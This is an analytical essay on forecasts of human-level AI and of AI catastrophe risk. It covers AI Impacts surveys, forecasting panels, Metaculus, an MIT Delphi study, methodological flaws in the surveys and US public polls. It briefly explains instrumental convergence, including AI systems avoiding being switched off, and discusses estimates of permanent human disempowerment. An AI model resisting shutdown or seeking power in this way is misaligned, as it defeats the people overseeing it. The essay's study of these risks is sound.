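The published date is the year in which F, the average of the researchers' probabilities, reaches 50%. If half of the researchers gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave it 10%, the average for 2040 would be 50%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. The real answers were widely scattered. The 2023 curve reached 10% in 2027, probably because a minority had very short timelines.

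The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the time remaining fell from 45 years to 37 mostly because six years had passed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the date moved twelve years earlier in the next survey round and another five in the one after that. By the end of 2024, HLMI was forecast to be 18 years away. If forecasts have kept moving as fast as they did between the last two rounds, a survey at the end of 2026 would give a date of about 2033, though that is only an extrapolation.

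The recent dates look less dramatic beside an older poll. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported answers experts gave in 2012 and 2013. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050, rising to 90% by 2075. HLMI in that poll only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. About a decade later, experts expected a much harder version in 2042.

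Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks have changed less. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. For the 32 that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. The first year of ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views of the distant future far more than their expectations for the next decade. The distant dates therefore look more like a general impression of how fast the field is moving than a sum of forecasts about its parts.

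Another reason for caution about these dates is that when AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for automating every task.

### How much danger researchers see

The table's column on outcomes like extinction combines answers to two questions. In the first, people divide 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, gives a median of 5% for this outcome and 20% for "extremely good". The 10% in the last row comes from the second question, which asks more directly about the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

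The median answer to the direct question doubled in fourteen months, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Opinion probably changed less than this suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that one of its four questions about such outcomes already had a median of 10% in 2023. That year, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, when AI Impacts pooled three wordings, the share was 51%.

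About a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 25% or more, which pulls the mean up to 18%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, gives the same mean and median. Nobody can check these estimates against a frequency, because the event has never happened, and the survey team warns that even experts may be inaccurate here.

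Many researchers think both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from HLMI are possible. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Researchers also disagree about whether AI development should slow down. In 2024, AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

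Researchers agree far more about safety research. The share who wanted it prioritised more was 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another survey of machine-learning researchers, put the figure at 68%, and AI Impacts has since found 69%, 70% and 72%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, while the forecast date for HLMI was stable. When that date then moved 17 years closer, support rose by only three points. Researchers' support for more safety work doesn't seem to come mainly from a belief that HLMI is close.

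The definition of "safety" probably explains part of this. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defined it for respondents as including work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. A researcher who considers extinction from AI far-fetched could easily want more of that work. The question was also relative to the current level of safety work, so a steady 70% means that most researchers wanted more than there was at the time of each survey, however much the field had grown in between.

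When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because researchers, like voters, can be very concerned about a risk that isn't foremost in their minds. A person can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. AI Impacts found the same pattern when it asked about the next thirty years. Of its respondents, 83% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77% in the manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in powerful AI with badly set goals.

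Many AI experts may not have studied the arguments about AI risk much. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. It is one of the oldest arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to read them, and a single survey of 111 people can't separate the two explanations. But the survey suggests that "most AI researchers aren't worried about this" is weaker evidence against the danger than it sounds, since many of them have never looked into it.

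### Who is missing

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarized the previous round, objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Grace and colleagues had checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits a survey team can look up, such as where somebody works, but it can't show whether people worried about AI risk were more willing to reply.

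If researchers who didn't answer in 2024 were only half as likely as those who did to give catastrophe a 10% chance or more, about 28% of everyone invited would hold that view, instead of 51%. That would still be thousands of published AI researchers.

Selection may also bias the dates that researchers forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect little progress in AI seldom make it their career. On the other hand, the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect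 the models or the security incidents of 2026.

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called an absurdly high number. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article reports that the head of a safety research team at Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These are individual estimates rather than survey results. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

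The trade publication Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five, so about two-thirds thought AGI was here or at most five years away.

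Yet 52% of the same researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must belong to both groups, and these researchers must either expect a breakthrough very soon or think one has just happened. The poll was small and online, so the exact percentages mean little. But the answers still point to dates much earlier than 2042. Although the poll's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI, two years of progress probably explain a good part of the gap.

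### Panels and forecasting sites

Surveys like these collect quick answers, and Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to fix both problems by surveying the same panel of experts repeatedly and putting the same questions to superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert expected it in 2050. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 and most of the panel agreeing that it has.

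That condition is easy to overlook. The institute itself once reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the figure was the average expert's estimate of the share of panel members who would pick the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

The panel's dates are hard to reconcile with those of AI Impacts. HLMI includes physical work and the institute's AGI doesn't, so HLMI should arrive later. But AI Impacts' respondents put it in 2042, eight years before the panel's experts expect AGI, even though they answered more than a year earlier, when the models were much weaker. Evidently the choice of respondents and questions can shift the date more than the difficulty of the milestone does. Quoting 2042 or 2050 as "what the experts think" leaves out at least a decade of uncertainty in each direction.

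The institute's best-known estimates of the chance of disaster come from a tournament it ran in 2022, before ChatGPT. Superforecasters and specialists spent months in teams trying to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates did not converge. The median AI specialist ended up with a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats the 3% figure without saying whose it is.

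The tournament's 3% is lower than the 10% in AI Impacts' last round, but the two figures are for different events. The tournament counted only extinction this century. AI Impacts' question also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, and its general version sets no deadline. The same person could consistently give both estimates.

A June 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported much higher percentages. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks,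 and the concentration of power.

These numbers sound alarming next to the tournament's, but the MIT study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars. The study is therefore strong evidence that experts expect large harms within five years, but little evidence about whether they expect existential ones. IDM reports that when MIT asked the experts for their top three concerns, only 27% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

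People who follow AI most closely tend to give the earliest dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first general AI system in October 2032, with about 1,900 people taking part. To count, a system has to pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human, assemble a model car from its instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. A system could do most office work and still not qualify because it failed to assemble the car. The median for a "weakly general" system, which requires no robotics, was August 2028.

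In a February 2026 survey conducted around a meeting on existential risk, the median year for AGI among 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety was 2033. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have an earlier timeline and put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

People who work on AI safety unsurprisingly have short timelines, since someone who expected AGI in 2080 would probably have chosen another job. This selection weakens their forecasts as independent evidence but doesn't show that they are wrong. The same suspicion applies to people with long timelines. A professor who has heard thirty years of failed promises about AI has reasons to discount the next one, whether or not it is true. According to Portfolio, even the institute's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, and those companies have an obvious interest in sounding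 confident.

The groups disagree most about the next three to five years, the period for which an agreed probability would most help people decide how urgent safety work is. The AI Futures forecasters think the crucial system will probably exist by the end of that period, while most of the institute's panel would be surprised if it did.

### How good the forecasts have been

One way to choose between these groups is to look at which has been right so far. The task forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys don't show that researchers always expect progress too late. AI Impacts asked about eighteen of the tasks in 2016, and when it asked again in 2022 and 2023, the new respondents gave later dates for fifteen of them. They also expected machines to replace truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons later than the 2016 group had. "AI researcher" was the only occupation with an earlier date, which matters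 because the shortest timelines depend on automated AI research.

By contrast, forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%.

Forecasts for 2025 itself were more accurate. At the start of the year, the project AI Digest collected predictions on several benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The best AI system of 2024 scored 0.61. Given eight hours, a typical human expert scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, participants expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance within the year. By May, AI had already beaten the typical expert. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI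 progress, later judged that the median forecast on such benchmarks had been mostly about right.

The participants in that exercise were an unusual group, whom Epoch AI describes, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% of them expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. So people with much shorter timelines than AI Impacts' respondents forecast one year of benchmark scores well.

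Forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress again in 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which requires success four times out of five instead of half the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Reaching 3.4 hours by then would mean doubling every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 onwards. But by 2026 the horizon was doubling about every four months, which would give more than six hours by the end of December.

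The horizon of one working week reported second-hand in the autumn is the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is still about an eighth as long, as it was in the spring, it has already reached about five hours. This is a rough inference from an unconfirmed number, but if it is right, the 80% horizon has exceeded both forecasts weeks before their target date.

The same experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would need only one and a quarter more doublings to get there, and the experts allowed between three and four years for them. Their two answers imply that progress would slow abruptly in 2027, to a doubling every two or three years. Some of them may have had a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of chips or power, but it seems more likely that they answered each question separately and didn't calculate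 the rate their answers implied. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

In 2022, the superforecasters thought AI was less likely to succeed at the Olympiad than the specialists did. By 2026, they expected both AGI and AI that can complete long software tasks sooner than the experts did. The superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting records, have apparently changed their minds the most, as they should have after being badly wrong.

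How much should anyone's AGI date shift because of a result like the Olympiad? Suppose you give a 20% chance to a "fast" view, in which AGI comes by the early 2030s, and 80% to a "slow" view, in which it comes around 2050. Suppose also that someone with the fast view would have given AI a 10% chance of gold by 2025, and someone with the slow view 5%. After the gold medal, the chance that the fast view is right becomes

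(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1/3.

The surprise matters, but less than the headlines implied. Gold by 2025 was unlikely on both views, and only the ratio between the two probabilities counts. The result would have been stronger evidence if the slow view had almost ruled it out. Repeating the calculation for every benchmark that models beat that year would also be a mistake, because they probably beat many of them for the same reason, which is that companies had learned to train models on problems with checkable answers.

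People who disagree about AI risk have looked for events that could settle the matter sooner, with little success. In one project, a group of sceptics and a group of worried people, about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, searched for near-term questions whose answers would bring them closer. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one point. They mainly disagreed about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which benchmark scores for 2026 don't measure.

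Forecasters' good record for 2025 supports short AGI timelines only indirectly. A forecaster can predict next year's scores well by extending a line on a chart, without knowing whether AI systems with high scores will soon be able to run a laboratory or a law firm. Two people could both have forecast RE-Bench perfectly and still be twenty years apart on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about whether the remaining obstacles are similar to those already overcome. The good record does remove one reason for dismissing short timelines, which was that the people who held them kept exaggerating what AI could do.

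Forecasts that are too slow have more practical consequences. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will pass eight hours in early 2027, more than three years before the latest date to which the institute's experts gave even odds. Those experts could still be right about 2050, but in that case a government that had scheduled its safety tests around their forecast would have lost most of the time it thought it had.

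## How the way timelines are asked for changes the answer

A government that schedules its safety tests around 2042 or 2050 is relying on a date that a survey team worked out from many people's answers. If the team had asked or calculated differently, the date could have been decades away from the one it published. AI Impacts gets from a question to a headline year in five steps:

1. Define a milestone, such as HLMI.
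2. Choose a question form. People can name the year by which the milestone has a given chance, or give the chance for a given year.
3. Fit a curve to each person's answers.
4. Combine the curves into one.
5. Report the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the best place to see how each step changes the answer, because random groups of respondents got different versions of the questions and the data are public.

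### Naming a year or naming a chance

In 2023, a random half of the respondents answered fixed-years questions, giving the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half answered fixed-probabilities questions, giving the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Both groups were describing three points on a curve, so their curves should have been similar. Grace and colleagues found that HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

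The difference is already there in the numbers people typed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to those raw answers. His medians also cover full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people:

| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities group: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years group: chance within a given time |
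|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

People also forecast later dates for narrower milestones when they were given a fixed year. Those asked how likely machines were to be able to replace shop assistants by 2043 typically said 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

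Because respondents were assigned to groups at random, the difference between the groups must come from the form of the question. The experiment can't show why the form matters, or which group's answers were closer to what researchers believe. Respondents may take the years offered as a hint about the relevant range, and give the earliest year a very low probability because it sounds too soon. AI Impacts could test this by offering some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 25, 50 and 100. If the two groups' curves differed, the list of years would be influencing the answers.

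Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon show a similar inconsistency. Members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but they didn't expect 8 hours until 2037, which implies a doubling about every seven years. The institute's experts gave forecasts that were inconsistent in the same way, but less so.

In a third approach, which didn't mention a date for HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities group. Human-level performance in one area is an easier target than HLMI, but the calculation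 also leaves out acceleration, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

The format of a question can also affect estimates of risk. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. She also says she knows of only one study that found the effect. Her first point is persuasive about the median, but some people who answer 1% may still mean something far smaller.

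### Every task or every occupation

Occupations consist of tasks, so by the time high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, full automation of labor (FAOL) should have arrived or be close. But the forecast dates for a 50% chance of each were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a gap of 56 years in 2024 (2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL).

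Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap between the two sets of answers, but they point out that the questions differ in more than the definition. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such an occupation may well lead them to give a later date for all jobs. Respondents may also not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they expect people to bar AI from at least one job. The definition tells them to consider feasibility and not adoption, so this would mean that many respondents ignored the instructions.

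Another difference is that only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears a world war has to ignore that risk when forecasting HLMI but may include it when forecasting FAOL. This can't be the whole explanation. On the 2023 curves, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. If the two were really the same event and the condition explained the whole gap, the chance of reaching 2051 without a major disruption could be at most 0.20/0.50, or 40%, so respondents would have to think a major disruption to science was at least 60% likely within 28 years.

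None of these explanations seems to have been tested directly, although testing them would take little effort. AI Impacts could give a random half of the FAOL group the condition about disruption, or ask about FAOL before the individual occupations.

The HLMI date is a forecast for a world in which research carries on, so the chance of HLMI by that date in the actual world is lower. The difference is small for early dates. If there were a 1% chance each year of a disruption that stopped AI research for good, the 2023 forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 would barely change, but the 50% chance by 2047 would fall to about 45%. It is unclear whether respondents would count a treaty that slows AI as a "negative disruption".

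People who quote the survey usually leave out the later date, the one for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. When AI Impacts announced the 2022 results, it described its own headline year as "biasedly" leaving out FAOL. People also misquote the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but describes HLMI as carrying out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the much easier standard from Müller and Bostrom's older poll.

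Asking about a harder milestone can also change the answers within a single group. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 22% of the researchers said AGI already exists, while 6% said the same of superintelligence, meaning AI considerably better than the best human experts across many fields.

### Three answers become a curve

The survey team fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This type of curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that poor fits tended to pass through two of the points and miss the third entirely. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

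The cause was how the team measured error. It chose the curve that minimised the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a miss of 5 percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. But near certainty, a few points can be a large change in the odds. Moving from 90% to 99.98% multiplies them by hundreds. Log loss, which penalises such misses heavily, fixed the worst cases, and so did curves that Adamczewski designed to pass through all three points.

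Curve fitting is the only step on the list that readers can safely ignore. He estimated that the original method fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly, but replacing it hardly changed the combined curve. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though much of the reason is probably that most of the original fits were acceptable. His replacement curves come from a commercial tool whose mathematics he hasn't published, but he has released the fitted results, and ordinary alternatives also made little difference.

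### Combining people who disagree

Combining the curves can matter much more. Suppose three forecasters think AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year but disagree about how high it is. Their medians, m, are 5, 50 and 100 years, and each has the curve

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

The median of the three forecasters' medians is 50 years. Averaging their probability curves instead gives a headline date of 29 years from now, when the first forecaster's probability is 98%, the second's is 33% and the third's is 18%, for an average of about 50%. Both methods use the same forecasts, but their dates differ by 21 years.

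The averaged curve is also sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the slowest forecaster changes her median from 100 years to 1,000, the averaged date moves from 29 years to 46, while the median of medians stays at 50. The averaged curve is also more spread out. In the original example, it reaches 10% after 2 years and 90% after 205, while the middle forecaster's curve reaches those levels after 8 and 166 years. Adamczewski also found in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations that the median curve starts below the average curve and later overtakes it.

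AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead would let some people's enormous answers distort the result. The mean answer for the time until HLMI has a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, against a median of 50. Another method, taking the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, and it only falls to 5.05% if the first person says 0.1% instead. The geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This method fails on the survey data because so many of the curves give probabilities of practically 0% or 100%, and a single one of those determines the result.

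Adamczewski chose the median, which gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or years. He also pooled HLMI and FAOL, giving them equal weight, on the grounds that they are two ways of asking one question. These are the results for the 2023 data, by his calculation:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
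| FAOL, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones pooled, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the middle FAOL figure.) Pooling accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. With HLMI alone, Adamczewski's methods give a 50% year very close to the published one, because the average and median curves happen to cross near that year. The effect of the median shows in the last column, where adding the FAOL answers produces an earlier date than HLMI alone, even though those answers are later.

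He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. For planning safety work, the average is probably more useful because it reflects the views of a minority who expect HLMI soon. If a third of the researchers give HLMI a 60% chance within ten years and the rest give it 0%, the average is 20% and the median is zero. A planner who can't tell which researchers are right should prepare for the 20% chance. But a few careless or extreme answers can also raise the average.

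Adamczewski is much more confident that surveys should show how much respondents disagree. The 95% confidence interval in the published charts is narrow because it only describes how precisely the survey measured the average. But on his pooled curve, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. He recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single year.

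### Predicting what the panel will say

Some milestones are too vague to check. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, so it asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The institute can count those choices then, but the predictions are easy to misread.

*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, included the statement about a 23% chance of rapid progress that the institute later had to reword. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The forum writer titotal apparently agreed with the reader who complained about the wording, and seems to have helped persuade the institute to change it.

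The complaint was right, because experts with very different beliefs could give the same answer. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both enter 23%, even though the first is certain that the dramatic outcome won't happen. Panelists also only had to choose the scenario closest to reality, so they could pick "rapid" even if AI had not yet cured any diseases. The corrected report refers to a scenario that matches only "some of these claims".

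The institute's AGI date of about 2050 has a smaller version of this problem, because a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists. If panelists are reluctant to admit that a system qualifies, the date they are forecasting will be later than the date the system arrives.

### Who answers, and who is listening

Better questions can't correct for bias from people who don't answer the survey. Grace's replies to this criticism in the *FAQ* are stronger than the low response rates suggest. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject of risk were driving sceptics away, more people should have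 left when they reached it.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject. She notes that a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which found far less concern about existential risk, had a response rate of just 4%.

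Most of these checks concern risk, and there is less evidence on whether nonresponse distorts the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for that would make the expected date slightly earlier. Nonresponse is a poor explanation for the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, since the response rate only fell from 17% to 15%. It could explain more of the five-year shift in the next round, when the rate fell to 10%.

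Little is known about the people who never opened the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts invited them to explain why, and got 12 replies. Two of the 12 said they stayed out partly to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and comparing their answers with the rest. This would test whether people who normally don't respond would answer differently, because the higher payment would bring in at least some of them.

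The shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies is a separate problem, but adding them in proportion to their numbers wouldn't change the average forecast much. On the 2023 curve, HLMI has a 20% chance by 2031. If company researchers made up an extra 5% of the sample and all of them said 90%, the average would rise to 23.5%. Their absence matters more if they know something the others don't, and a survey that counts everyone equally can't account for that.

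Forecasters of all kinds may also have reasons to sound confident or shade their answers to suit an audience. A company gains investors by promising that AGI is close, a professor may fear looking gullible, and someone who wants a treaty may prefer an alarming number. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade Research interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

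There is little evidence about the size of this effect. One reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that the survey's risk estimates were higher than about 11 of some 15 earlier estimates, many of them from named individuals. People may be more cautious in public, but the survey may also have reached a more worried group. Comparing the same people's public and anonymous forecasts would help separate these explanations.

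Critics have also suspected AI Impacts of trying to please its funders. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

### What a planner can take from the surveys

Even within the 2023 round, the 50% date depends on how the question is asked. It is 2040 if researchers name a year for HLMI, 2057 if they estimate the probability of HLMI by given years, and 2116 if the question is about occupations. A minister who hears that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore learns very little about how long she has.

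The direction of change is much more reliable. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, and both moved earlier again in 2024. For HLMI, the question form that produced later dates still gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast did in 2022.

One result doesn't depend on fitted curves or averages. In all four combinations of milestone and question form, at least about 15% of respondents gave the milestone a 10% or greater chance of arriving within ten years. For HLMI, at least half did. Only nonresponse could seriously undermine this result. Unless the people who didn't reply are very different from those who did, a planner can't dismiss early arrival as the opinion of a few eccentrics.

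The headline dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, but the choice of milestone has less effect than that gap suggests on whether to prepare for an early or a late arrival. That decision depends on the ratio of the early scenario's probability to the late scenario's. The average fixed-years answers give HLMI an 18% chance in the first ten years and another 36% in the following thirty. They give FAOL a 6% chance in the first ten years and another 19% in the following forty. If the late scenario will receive ten times as much safety work, as in Cotton-Barratt's estimates, one more unit of work on the early scenario is worth about 5 times as much as one on the late scenario using the HLMI figures, and about 3 times as much using the FAOL figures.

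The size of the benefit is less certain, because work on early scenarios is worth only a third as much in absolute terms if FAOL is the better guide. The conclusion also depends on using means rather than medians. The median respondent gave FAOL no chance within ten years, so a planner who relied on that group's median would do no work on early scenarios.

Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on what will happen. She regards the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, and warns against acting on the exact numbers. A government planning a four-year safety programme could commission some of that analysis. It could ask researchers how likely it is that a precisely described system will exist before the programme ends, put the question in both forms, and see how much the wording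 changes the answer.

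## What the public says about AI risk, and how highly it ranks

A government that funds a safety programme because AI might arrive early has to defend the cost to voters. People who think the work is urgent often assume that voters aren't interested, which is one reading of the premise that attention to AI's risks is low. Pollsters gathered plenty of evidence on voters' interest in the autumn of 2026, at least for the United States.

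### What people say when a pollster raises the subject

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's own account, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Ipsos also named some possible consequences of AI's growth and asked how great the risk of each was:

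| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of American adults is close to 90 million people, so the fear of extinction isn't a fringe view. It also doesn't obviously conflict with the views of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 10% at the end of 2024. Someone who believed that estimate could reasonably call the risk high.

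But another result from the same poll makes the 33% harder to interpret. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, even though chatbots already help with tasks such as writing emails. Taken literally, these results mean that about as many Americans see a high risk of human extinction as see a big chance of easier everyday tasks. Some respondents were probably expressing a general dislike of AI by rating its harms as more likely and its benefits as less likely. Their fear may be sincere, but they may not have thought about how AI could kill everyone.

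The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the polling centre NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

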